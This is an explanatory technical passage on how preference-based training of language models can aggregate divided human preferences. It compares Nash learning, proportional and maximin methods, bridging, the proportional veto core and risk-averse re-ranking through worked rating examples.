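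A maximal lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 45% of raters rank A over C over B, 30% rank C over B over A, and 25% rank B over A over C. A beats C by 40 percentage points, C beats B by 50, and B beats A by 10. The maximal lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, which gives each response an average margin of zero against the lottery. For example, B's 10-point lead over A, weighted by 50%, cancels its 50-point deficit against C, weighted by 10%. C gets the smallest share even though the fewest raters put it last, so randomising among responses does not necessarily favour a broadly acceptable one.

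Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model. Training has three steps:

1. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of raters would prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't have to give each response a single score, so it can represent circular preferences.
2. The language model writes a response to a prompt, and an opponent, usually an earlier version of the same model, writes another. The preference model predicts which one raters would prefer.
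3. Training makes winning responses more likely, and the process repeats against newer opponents.

The goal is a model at equilibrium, meaning that no other model would win more than half the comparisons against it. In the two-camp example, a model that gives A and B equally often is not at equilibrium, because a model that always gives A would beat it 55% of the time. A model that always gives A is at equilibrium, because no change would improve its chance of winning.

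Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that the two games differ only in scoring, since a win rate is half the margin plus one half. Halpern and colleagues add that the match is exact only when the list of responses is fixed and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

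Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for maximal lotteries partly from Arrow's theorem, citing a 2020 proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to random choice. They also mention a traditional view that a Condorcet winner is a consensus choice. That description fits C in the three-camp example, but not A in the two-camp example, where 40% of raters rank A last.

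Asking a Nash-trained model for several responses wouldn't help the smaller camp either, because every response in the two-camp example would be A. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that drawing more responses from such a model does not, in general, meet the paper's standard of universal alignment.

### Giving each camp its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to how sharply Nash learning and RLHF without a penalty react to a narrow lead. If slightly more than half the raters prefer the first of two responses, both methods choose it every time. If a few raters change their minds, both methods switch completely to the other response.

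They propose two conditions for avoiding this. Let $w_k$ be the share of raters who put response $y_k$ first, and let $\pi(y_k)$ be the probability that the model gives it. Population-proportional alignment requires

$$\pi(y_k) \ge \alpha\, w_k$$

where $\alpha$ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and can vary with the raters' preferences. At $\alpha = 1$, each response appears exactly as often as raters put it first. A smaller $\alpha$ allows a weaker link, but every response that somebody puts first must still have some chance. Borda and maximal lotteries fail even this weak version, because they can give a large camp's favourite no chance at all.

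The other condition, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a camp can gain by misreporting its preferences. If the camp's share of the population is $w_k$, its favourite's probability can't exceed $\gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$. For a camp of 40%, the limit is 40% when $\gamma_1 = 1$ and 70% when $\gamma_1 = 0.5$.

Choosing a rater at random and giving that person's favourite meets both conditions in full. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. In the two-camp example it gives A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. But a developer can't calculate these probabilities from pairwise comparisons alone, because different populations can produce the same pairwise results. Suppose the raters form five equal groups with the rankings ACB, ABC, CAB, CBA and BAC. Every comparison has the same 60% to 40% result as in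 the two-camp example, but now 40% of raters put C first.

Kim and colleagues therefore work out every distribution of first choices consistent with the comparisons, and choose probabilities close to that range. This also helps compromises such as C. The comparisons in the two-camp example are consistent with a population in which 40% put C first, so any method that meets the proportionality condition using comparisons alone must give C some chance.

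They also add an adjustable setting that moves the result from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner. They report that the method worked in tests on both recommendation tasks and language models.

### Sets of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models that disagree with one another, instead of changing how a single score affects the chatbot. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues give each reward model a weight and aim for pairwise calibration, which means that for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of raters who prefer it. Two reward models are enough in the two-camp example. One, with a weight of 60%, ranks A over C over B, and the other, with a weight of 40%, ranks them in the opposite order.

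The method doesn't require information about which camp a rater belongs to. The researchers train the first reward model on the shares of raters who preferred each response, then train each new one on the errors that remain and adjust the weights. They prove that the number of models needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of raters. They also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme preferences with only a limited loss of accuracy.

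They tested the method on four datasets, three with human raters and one with simulated preferences. Sets of two to four reward models matched the raters' shares better than any single reward model could, and the improvement tapered off at around six models. But this comparison assumed that a single reward model predicts every rater will choose the response it scores higher. On a 60–40 split, that prediction is wrong by at least 40 percentage points. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict probabilities, and in the two-camp example its predictions are within about 3 points of the true shares. The result shows that a set of reward models can represent a divided vote, but not that it predicts raters' choices better than the probabilities from an ordinary reward model.

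The reward models differed in what they favoured. The researchers had them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. For three of the datasets, most prompts were on controversial or value-laden topics. Among the models trained on one of the human datasets, some pairs tended to rank responses in opposite orders. The researchers did not check whether these differences matched real camps of people, and they acknowledge that the original groups cannot be recovered from comparisons that don't identify the raters.

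### Taking turns or sharing a response

Proportional methods protect the smaller camp from being ignored, but they can do so by giving each camp's divisive favourite in turn. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their condition depends only on people's first choices, so it does not count the support for C, which is everyone's second choice and nobody's first.

The ratings from the police example show how much harm this can do. Suppose raters give their own camp's favourite 5, the compromise 4 and the other camp's favourite 1, and the chatbot answers each rater once.

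| What the chatbot gives | Average rating from the 60% | Average rating from the 40% | Raters who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.0 | 1.0 | 40% |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 48% |
| Always C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

Taking turns is fairer to the smaller camp than always giving A, but it gives more people their last choice. Both camps would be better off with C. The objection is therefore strong when people have a compromise they like, and it weakens as the compromise gets worse. If everyone rated C at 2, both camps would prefer taking turns.

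The type of request matters too. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps using the same name for the doctor in a short story. Variety is useful there, and a reader who dislikes one story can ask for another. But someone who asks about police funding may see only one answer and take it as the chatbot's considered view. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that no single training process is likely to suit every quality developers want, and it treats neglecting the minority as a failure only where the minority's preferences are ethically important.

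Always giving the compromise response also has a drawback. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods meant to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable responses to one. A developer could avoid both problems by giving each user the response that suits them. In the example, everyone would then get a 5. But this requires knowing which camp each user belongs to, and Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers and increase polarisation.

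Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use a calibrated set of trained models. The system can choose among the models at random, in proportion to their weights, which they think is especially useful for creative work. It can also choose the model that fits a user's stated preference, or collect responses from all the models and either show the range or combine them into one consensus statement. For highly contested issues, they say a neutral answer is often safer than reproducing the population's disagreement.

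Combining the responses may not produce C. In the two-camp example, a language model trained hard on the first reward model writes A, and one trained on the second writes B, so C is not among the responses the system combines. But each reward model ranks C above the other camp's favourite, so a developer could find C by using both to score all three responses and choosing the one whose lowest rank is best. This is the idea behind maximin training.

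## How averaged scores can favour what a minority strongly prefers

Counting which response each rater prefers ignores how much they prefer it. A developer can take strength of preference into account by averaging ratings instead, but a minority with strong preferences can then outweigh the majority. Suppose raters score two responses from 0 to 10:

| Response | Score from 30% of raters | Score from the other 70% | Average |
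|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 5.1 |

D has the higher average, although 70% of raters prefer C. A reward model trained on these ratings would score D above C, whereas a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons would score C 0.85 higher than D.

The result depends on the minority's share of raters, $m$, the number of points by which the minority prefers D, $g$, and the number of points by which the majority prefers C, $l$. D has the higher average when

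$$m\,g > (1-m)\,l, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad m > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

Here $g$ is 5 and $l$ is 2, so the minority must make up more than two-sevenths of the raters, or about 28.6%, to win. The range of the scale limits how small a winning minority can be. If everyone in the majority prefers C by at least one point, the minority must make up more than 9.1% of raters on a scale from 0 to 10, and more than 20% on a scale from 1 to 5.

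The same condition explains why the compromise had the best average in the police example. A's supporters rated it one point above the compromise and its opponents rated it three points below, so A would have needed the support of more than 75% of raters to have the higher average. Averaging can therefore favour either a divisive response or a broadly acceptable one, depending on how much each camp gains or loses.

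### Why ratings and comparisons give different winners

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on unlimited ratings learns each response's average rating. For D, the average squared error of a score $s$ is $0.3(10-s)^2 + 0.7(3-s)^2$, which is smallest at D's average rating, $s = 5.1$. The calculation doesn't involve C, so adding or removing other candidates doesn't change D's score, whereas it can under Borda.

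Comparisons contain less information than scores. If the 30% gave D a 6 instead of a 10, its average would fall to 3.9, but they would still pick it over C, so C would still win 70% to 30%. When raters always pick the response they prefer, even unlimited comparisons can't show which response has the higher average score.

The two methods can still agree under the condition from Siththaranjan and colleagues described earlier, which requires raters' deviations from a response's average to be independent from one response to the next and to follow the same distribution for every response. If one response then has a higher average than another, its scores have the same distribution, shifted upwards. It beats any third response at least as often as the response with the lower average does, and it wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two, so its Borda score is higher too.

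This condition fits random mistakes and quirks of taste, but not raters who divide into camps. In the score example, everyone's deviation for C is zero, while the deviations for D are +4.9 and −2.1. In the police example, the deviations aren't independent either, because raters who score A above its average score B below its average.

### The case for counting strength of preference

Utilitarians hold that the best choice is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so they would count a large benefit to a few people as well as small benefits to many. The college-aid example shows the appeal of this. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's users come from high-income families, a share that Siththaranjan and colleagues use as an illustration, and that users give these invented ratings:

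| Answer | Score from the 80% with high incomes | Score from the 20% with low incomes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Pell Grants | 6 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Leaves them out | 7 | 3 | 6.2 |

Raters prefer the answer that leaves the grants out in 80% of comparisons. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, training with an optimisation strength of 10 makes the chatbot mention the grants in fewer than one in a million answers. Recruiting more low-income raters would make the answer that mentions the grants win only once they made up half of all raters, whereas an eighth is enough when scores are averaged.

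A response that a minority strongly prefers need not be divisive. In this example, the answer with the higher average is also the more broadly acceptable one. Both groups rate the answer that includes the grants at 6 or higher, while low-income students give the other answer a 3.

However, the same numbers could describe a question about an election. The 20% could be partisans who give 10 to an answer that blames the other party and 3 to a neutral one, while everyone else mildly prefers the neutral answer. The partisan answer would win by 6.8 to 6.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues see this danger in catering to the most extreme preferences. The ratings don't show whether the minority needs an answer or only feels strongly about it. The utilitarian argument is therefore more convincing for practical information, where a developer can ask whether an answer helped, than for political questions,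 where people may sincerely rate an answer by how much it agrees with them.

A developer can also reduce the weight of high scores without ignoring them. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules that combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$ of $N$ raters as follows:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

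As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary average. A negative $\alpha$ gives low scores more weight. With $\alpha = -0.1$, D's score falls to 4.6 and C wins with 5.0, but the answer that mentions Pell Grants still wins by 6.7 to 6.1. The partisan answer would win by the same margin, because it has the same ratings as the Pell Grants answer.

### Differences in how people use the scale

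Averaging treats a 10 as meaning the same thing from every rater. If the 30% were equally enthusiastic but scored more cautiously, giving D an 8, D's average would be 4.5 and C would win. People who use the whole scale have more influence than people who keep their scores between 4 and 6.

Generous raters are less of a problem if everyone rates every response, because adding a point to all of one person's scores raises every average equally. In practice, each rater sees only a few responses, so a response that happens to get generous raters has an advantage.

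The developer could rescale each person's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With only C and D, this gives C an average of 0.7 and D an average of 0.3, the same shares as in a majority vote. In the college-aid example, rescaling would again remove the grants. With more responses, rescaling keeps some information about strength of preference, but it still treats a rater who hardly cares which response wins like one who cares a lot.

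Another option is to multiply the raters' scores instead of adding them. Doubling all of one person's scores then doesn't change which response wins, but adding a point to all of them can, so a rater's generosity can affect the result even when everyone rates everything. Park and colleagues mention a version that solves this by first subtracting each person's lowest score from all their scores. With only C and D, however, that version produces a tie, because each response is somebody's lowest and both products are therefore zero.

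### Exaggerated ratings

Raters who know that a developer will average their scores can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the 30% think D deserves an 8. If they report 8, D averages 4.5, but if they all report 10, it averages 5.1 and wins. Park and colleagues give the example of online rating systems, where users may leave extreme scores to pull the overall rating towards their own view.

The majority can exaggerate too. If both camps give their favourite 10 and the other response 0, C averages 7 and D averages 3, so the result again matches a majority vote. The risk is greatest when one camp exaggerates and the other rates honestly.

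An average at least limits how far one rater can shift the result by exaggerating. Park and colleagues give an example of a different rule, under which raters divide 100% of their support between two answers. The rule takes the lowest support each answer receives from any rater, then rescales the two figures to add up to 100%. In the example, one rater gives the first answer 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. If everyone is honest, the first answer gets 33%. If the one rater claims to support it at 87%, it gets 60%, however many other raters there are. With 100 raters, the same lie would raise a simple average only from 20.4% to 20.7%.

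To discourage lying, Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the effect of their reports on everyone else. The charge is the difference between how far the others are from the actual result and how far they would be from the result that suited them best. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is then each rater's best strategy whatever the others do, provided raters care only about this charge and how close the result is to their own opinion. Developers normally pay annotators, so charging them would be a major change.

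### How far comparisons prevent exaggeration

Raters cannot exaggerate in comparisons when there are only two responses, but they can still gain by misreporting their preferences when there are more, as the three-camp example showed.

Raters can again exaggerate their preferences if the developer uses comparisons to estimate how strongly each rater feels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the preference of someone who picks D over C 99% of the time appears more than five times as strong as that of someone who picks D 70% of the time. A rater who mildly prefers D can therefore make that preference look strong by always choosing D.

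Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who imitate other preferences in this way. They prove that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one method designed for diverse preferences almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody cares about. This is a worst case. Ordinary training is probably less exposed, because it pools everyone's comparisons and a single rater contributes only a small share of them.

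Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method with $k$ raters never rewards lying, the raters' average satisfaction can be as low as $1/k$ of the best possible. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two responses. That rater may want something everyone else dislikes, and those two responses may be nearly worthless to everyone. Picking the rater at random also gives people no reason to lie, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example. In the score example, random picking would select D 30% of the time.

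Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that only approximately removes the reward for lying. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of a response, then uses the median of these estimates instead of the average. A rater whose estimate is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. Under additional assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons, and the result approaches the best average as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

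However, a median doesn't give extra weight to honest strong preferences either. If a developer used median ratings in the college-aid example, the answer that mentions Pell Grants would get 6 and the other would get 7, so the developer would choose the answer that leaves the grants out.

### Distortion

Using comparisons can lower average satisfaction. Researchers measure this loss for a given population by dividing the best achievable average by the average that the method delivers. In the college-aid example, leaving out the grants gives a ratio of 6.8 to 6.2, or about 1.1. A method's worst possible loss, called its distortion, is the largest ratio that any population could produce.

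Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate distortion for raters who sometimes pick the response they like less. Each person values every response between 0 and 1, and picks $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(z)))$, where $u$ is that person's value for a response and $\eta$ is the comparison sharpness. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\eta$.)

These inconsistent choices contain some information about strength of preference, because people choose more consistently when they care more. If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the gap in value, the share of comparisons it wins would depend only on the average values. The curve is nearly straight when $\eta$ is small but flattens when $\eta$ is large, so strong preferences then count for less than they do in an average.

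Dividing the scores in the score example by 10 shows the effect. At $\eta = 1$, D wins 50.2% of comparisons with C. At $\eta = 4.6$, where people pick their least favourite response over their favourite only 1% of the time, D wins 47.2%. If raters always pick the response they prefer, D wins 30%. The result is close to a ranking by average score when raters are inconsistent, and close to a majority vote when they are consistent.

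Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose $\eta$ is 4.6, and about 19% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out about even, so no method can identify the special response, although its average value is 2.3 times that of any other. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

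$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large, and 2.34 when $\eta$ is 4.6. Their results for the two main training methods are:

| Method | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash learning | About η/2 |
| Standard training, free to move away from the starting model | At least about η, and at most of order η² |
| Standard training, required to stay near the starting model | Can grow exponentially with η |
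| Standard training, with the two responses in a pair not drawn independently | Can be unlimited |

Nash learning matches the best possible guarantee, even when the model must stay near its starting behaviour. A Nash-trained model wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest average value, so its average can't be too far below the best. For standard training without a limit on how far the model can move from its starting behaviour, the upper bound is 5.5 when $\eta$ is 4.6.

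The exponential result comes from an unusual case in which comparison training favours a tiny minority. Suppose 5% of people value response F at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95% value G at 1, E at 0.22 and F at 0. G appears in the training comparisons a hundred times as often as E or F, so the scores of E and F depend mainly on how often people prefer them to G.

At $\eta = 4.6$, F beats G 5.9% of the time and E beats G 5.1% of the time, so F gets a higher score than E. If the starting model almost never writes G and training can't change that, the model learns to give F, even though E has a higher average value (0.21 versus 0.05) and about 70% of people would pick E over F.

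This case arises only when the responses in the training comparisons differ greatly from those the starting model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how large the distortion can be when the two sets of responses match.

### Low distortion and divisive responses

A method can have low distortion and still choose divisive responses. In the score example, D has the best average, so choosing it gives a ratio of 1, although 70% of raters give it only a 3. In the 19% example, the response that no method could identify was also divisive, so distortion can come from failing to choose a divisive response. Gölz and colleagues call high average satisfaction necessary but not sufficient when users have diverse preferences.

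Nash learning has a better guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily protect compromises either. In the two-camp example, each camp's ratings of 5 for its own favourite, 4 for the compromise and 1 for the other camp's favourite convert to values of 1, 0.75 and 0.

At $\eta = 4.6$, C beats A in 53% of comparisons because A's supporters like C almost as much and often pick it, while A's opponents almost never pick A. At $\eta = 10$, A beats C in 55% of comparisons. Standard training and Nash learning therefore both choose C at $\eta = 4.6$ and A at $\eta = 10$, although nobody's opinion of the responses has changed.

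Distortion uses an average over the whole population, so it can also hide a group that does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups that the developer names in advance, such as age groups. The method learns a separate mix of responses for each group and gives people who belong to several groups a weighted blend of those groups' mixes. Each new comparison updates the mixes for all of that person's groups.

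With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single mix of responses for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method by using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups based on age and coffee expertise. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning did worse than random choice because it raised satisfaction in the population as a whole but lowered it in several groups.

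In a second test, a language model playing sixteen different personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 with their method and 1.36 with Nash learning. The researchers chose groups partly by looking at a reserved portion of each dataset. Neither test involved a politically contested question, so the improvement could be larger or smaller on prompts like the one about police funding.

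The method requires data on which groups each user belongs to, both during training and when the chatbot answers. It improves results by giving different groups different responses. If the groups match the camps in the police example, one camp gets A and the other gets B, and both have a distortion of 1. If the groups are based on age and each includes people from both camps, the guarantee covers only each age group's average, so the smaller camp in a group may still get its last choice.

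## Rules that require support from every camp

When a method adds up support, one camp can outweigh another by being larger or feeling more strongly. Other methods give each camp some power to block a response it dislikes. These methods differ in what the developer must know about the raters and in how large a camp must be before its objection counts.

### Maximin training

The maximin rule takes each response's lowest camp rating and chooses the response for which that rating is highest. In the police example, these ratings are 1 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C, so C wins. The sizes of the camps make no difference, so C would still win if 99 of the 100 raters favoured the shift.

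Chakraborty and colleagues applied this rule to language models in 2024, in a method called MaxMin-RLHF. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe how it works:

1. The developer sorts raters into groups, using known labels or an algorithm that finds clusters in their choices.
2. A separate Bradley–Terry reward model learns from each group's comparisons.
3. Training finds the group whose reward model gives the chatbot's responses the lowest average score, and pushes the chatbot towards responses that this group prefers.

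If $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$ and $\beta$ is again the optimisation strength, the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

(The paper uses $\beta$ for the size of the penalty, so its formula has $\beta$ where this one has $1/\beta$.) The only change from ordinary training is that the lowest group average replaces the single reward score.

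The objective does not always lead to a compromise. If both camps rated C at 2 instead of 4, the chatbot would learn to alternate between A and B, which would give each camp an average of 3. The split would be even if one camp were nine times as large as the other. Each camp's average also covers all prompts, so a camp can do badly on one prompt if it does well on others.

Comparing the groups' scores is also a problem, because raters' comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores, and the developer has to choose a common zero point. Suppose the reward model for A's supporters gave A, C and B scores of 15, 14 and 11 instead of 5, 4 and 1. It would predict the same choices, but B's supporters would now always look worse off, so training would choose B.

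The rule also works less well for small groups. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments, in which a language model wrote film reviews for a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred short ones. The reviews scored worse with smaller minorities, and the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's. The rule protects a camp of 1% as much as a camp of 50%, but the smaller camp's reward model learns from far fewer comparisons, and training can protect only the preferences that the reward model has learned.

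Mukherjee and colleagues therefore let the groups share part of a reward model:

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u \rangle$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and response. The matrix $B$ combines these features into a smaller number of traits, and $w_u$ contains the weights that group $u$ puts on those traits. Everyone's comparisons help to fit $B$, so a small group's own data is needed mainly to fit its weights.

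They tested this on film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue. For film reviews, the simulated majority wanted short reviews, while the minority put 70% of its weight on positive tone and 30% on shortness. For maths problems, both simulated groups put 20% of their weight on correctness. The majority put the other 80% on brevity, while the minority put it on detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score for the trained model's responses on these two tasks.

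| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared model | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin training with the groups' true preferences, instead of learned reward models, scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. For the smallest minorities, reward models with shared traits came closer to these scores than separate models did. On maths, they did worse than separate models once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared traits fitted it less well. The maths results are erratic, since separate models did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority.

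The review and maths tasks were both designed so that the groups shared a preference, either for shortness or for correctness. Camps on a political question may agree about clarity and accuracy but rank the main positions in opposite orders. Sharing would then help with what they agree on, but each camp's own data would still have to show where they differ. The table also reports only the minority's scores, so it does not show whether the two groups would accept the same response.

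### Bridging

Bridging ranks items by the approval they receive from people who usually disagree. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the online discussion platforms Polis and Remesh use bridging to decide which user statements to present. The ranking favours statements with high approval in every cluster of users.

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, a simple version gives each response the lowest approval rate it has in any group:

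$$\text{score}(y) = \min_{g}\; \text{approval}_g(y)$$

If a rating of 4 counts as approval in the police example, A and B score 0% and C scores 100%. This is the maximin rule applied to approval rates. The groups' scores don't need a common zero point, but one group may still approve of things more readily than another.

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, does not need raters to state their group. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from the pattern of ratings. Its basic formula predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

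$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The first two terms are the overall average and the rater's general generosity. The product $f_u f_n$ is the part of the rating that depends on whether the rater and the note lean the same way or opposite ways. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal apart from its leaning, and the algorithm selects notes with a high $i_n$.

The same formula can score the responses about police funding. Suppose the two camps are equal in size, one has $f_u = 1$ and the other has $f_u = -1$, and approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0. If we leave out the first two terms for simplicity, A has $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0.5$, so the formula predicts 1 from its supporters and 0 from its opponents. B has $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = -0.5$. C has $i_n = 1$ and $f_n = 0$, so it ranks first.

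The result depends on where the middle of the scale is, and ratings alone don't determine that. If the developer centres the scale on the average rater and 90% of raters support A, A's $i_n$ rises to 0.9, its approval rate. C still wins with 1, but a slightly less popular compromise would lose to A. This kind of bridging works best when many raters come from each side.

Chooi and colleagues cite evidence that Community Notes reduces engagement with misinformation and slows its spread, but they point out that such methods lack formal guarantees. The evidence also concerns short factual notes. To infer chatbot raters' viewpoints in the same way, a developer would need to know which ratings came from the same person and to have raters judge many of the same responses.

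### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues prefer a rule that gives each set of raters a veto in proportion to its size. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the idea, the proportional veto core, in 1981. Take a pool of $m$ responses and $n$ raters. A coalition $T$ of raters can block a response if there is a set $S$ of other responses that every member prefers to it, and

$$\frac{|S|}{m} > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

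A coalition can block a response only if its share of the raters plus the share of the pool it prefers to that response exceeds 100%. The core is the set of responses that no coalition can block.

In the two-camp example, the 40% camp prefers both B and C to A. Its 40% plus two-thirds of the pool comes to 106.7%, which is over 100%, so it can block A. The 60% camp can block B in the same way. Each camp prefers only one response to C, so the totals against C are 93.3% for the larger camp and 73.3% for the smaller one. Neither camp can block C, so C is the only response in the core.

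The result changes if the camps are 70% and 30%. The smaller camp's total against A is now 96.7%, which is too low to block A. The larger camp's total against C, the compromise, is 103.3%, so it can block C in favour of A. With three responses, the compromise is the only one in the core as long as each camp has more than a third of the raters. If one camp has less than a third, the core contains only the majority's favourite.

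A larger pool of responses gives small camps more precise vetoes. With ten responses, a 30% camp whose members all rank them in the same order can block its two least favourites. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Even a 2% minority could block the insult, because its members prefer the neutral summaries that make up 99% of the pool.

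#### Finding a response in the core

One procedure starts with one more response than there are raters. Each rater in turn removes their least favourite of the remaining responses. The last response left wins, and it is always in the core. In any coalition, each member removed a response they liked less than the winner, so none of those responses can be in the set that the whole coalition prefers to the winner. That set is therefore too small for the coalition to block the winner.

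For a small pool, veto by consumption has the same effect. Each response starts with equal weight, and all raters reduce the weight of their least favourite remaining response at the same rate. In the two-camp example, the 60% eliminate B and then start on C. The 40% eliminate A before C's weight runs out, so C wins as the last response left.

A developer can't ask everyone about every response a language model might write, so Chooi and colleagues sample both the model's responses and the raters who remove them. They measure a response's distance from the core by its critical ε, the largest amount by which any coalition's total exceeds 100%. In the two-camp example, the critical ε is 6.7 percentage points for A, 26.7 for B and zero for C.

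They prove that the number of samples needed does not depend on how many people there are, though it is still large. To be 95% sure of finding a response within 10 points of the core, their formula requires about 10,800 responses and nearly as many questions, in each of which a rater picks the worst remaining response. With pairwise comparisons instead, their simplest procedure would need about 58 million. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

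With very few raters, a divisive response can win. If two randomly chosen raters each remove one response in the two-camp example, C wins 48% of the time, A 36% and B 16%.

#### Tests with simulated raters

In practice, modest samples may be enough. Chooi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, play 100 people with different backgrounds. The model wrote a statement on a political topic for each person and ranked all the statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule chose a winner using only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers measured how far that winner was from the core for all 100 people and 100 statements. The table gives the average distance in percentage points for two of the six topics.

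| Rule | Abortion | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Borda | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 1.33 |
| Random choice | 6.09 | 1.03 |
| First choices | 8.65 | 2.68 |

The Habermas machine is a 2024 system in which a language model drafts statements for a group and the group votes on them. It uses the Schulze rule, which always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. Chooi and colleagues argue that this rule is a poor choice for finding common ground because it lets a narrow majority override everyone else.

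The veto method came closest to the core, as expected, since it is designed to do that. On all six topics, Borda came second and choosing by first choices did worse than choosing at random. The standard rules ranked in the same order in datasets of real preferences. These results support the view that Borda tends to favour compromises when the pool contains many responses.

The distances are also small. A statement that 40% of people ranked last out of 100 would have a distance of 39 points, so even random choice usually avoided statements that a large camp ranked last. The same language model wrote and ranked the statements, and real people may disagree more sharply.

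A compromise written by a language model is not always a safe substitute for these rules. When GPT was given only the topic of abortion and wrote a common-ground statement, the statement's distance from the core was 1.0 points for the mixed population but 27.8 for a population of conservatives. A random statement from the conservative pool averaged 17.5. Describing the people to GPT reduced the distance to 10.7, compared with 0.1 for veto by consumption.

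### Risk-averse re-ranking

A developer can also penalise responses whose ratings are uneven, without sorting raters into groups. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, do this when the chatbot answers, so the language model needs no retraining. It writes several candidates for a prompt, and the system chooses the one with the highest value of

$$V(y) = -\frac{1}{\rho}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\rho\, r_i(y)}\right)$$

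where $r_1(y), \dots, r_n(y)$ are the ratings of response $y$ and $\rho$ is the risk aversion. (The paper calls it $\beta$.) This is the formula from Park and colleagues with $\alpha = -\rho$, so low ratings count for more. As $\rho$ grows, $V$ approaches the lowest rating, which gives the maximin rule with each rater as a separate camp.

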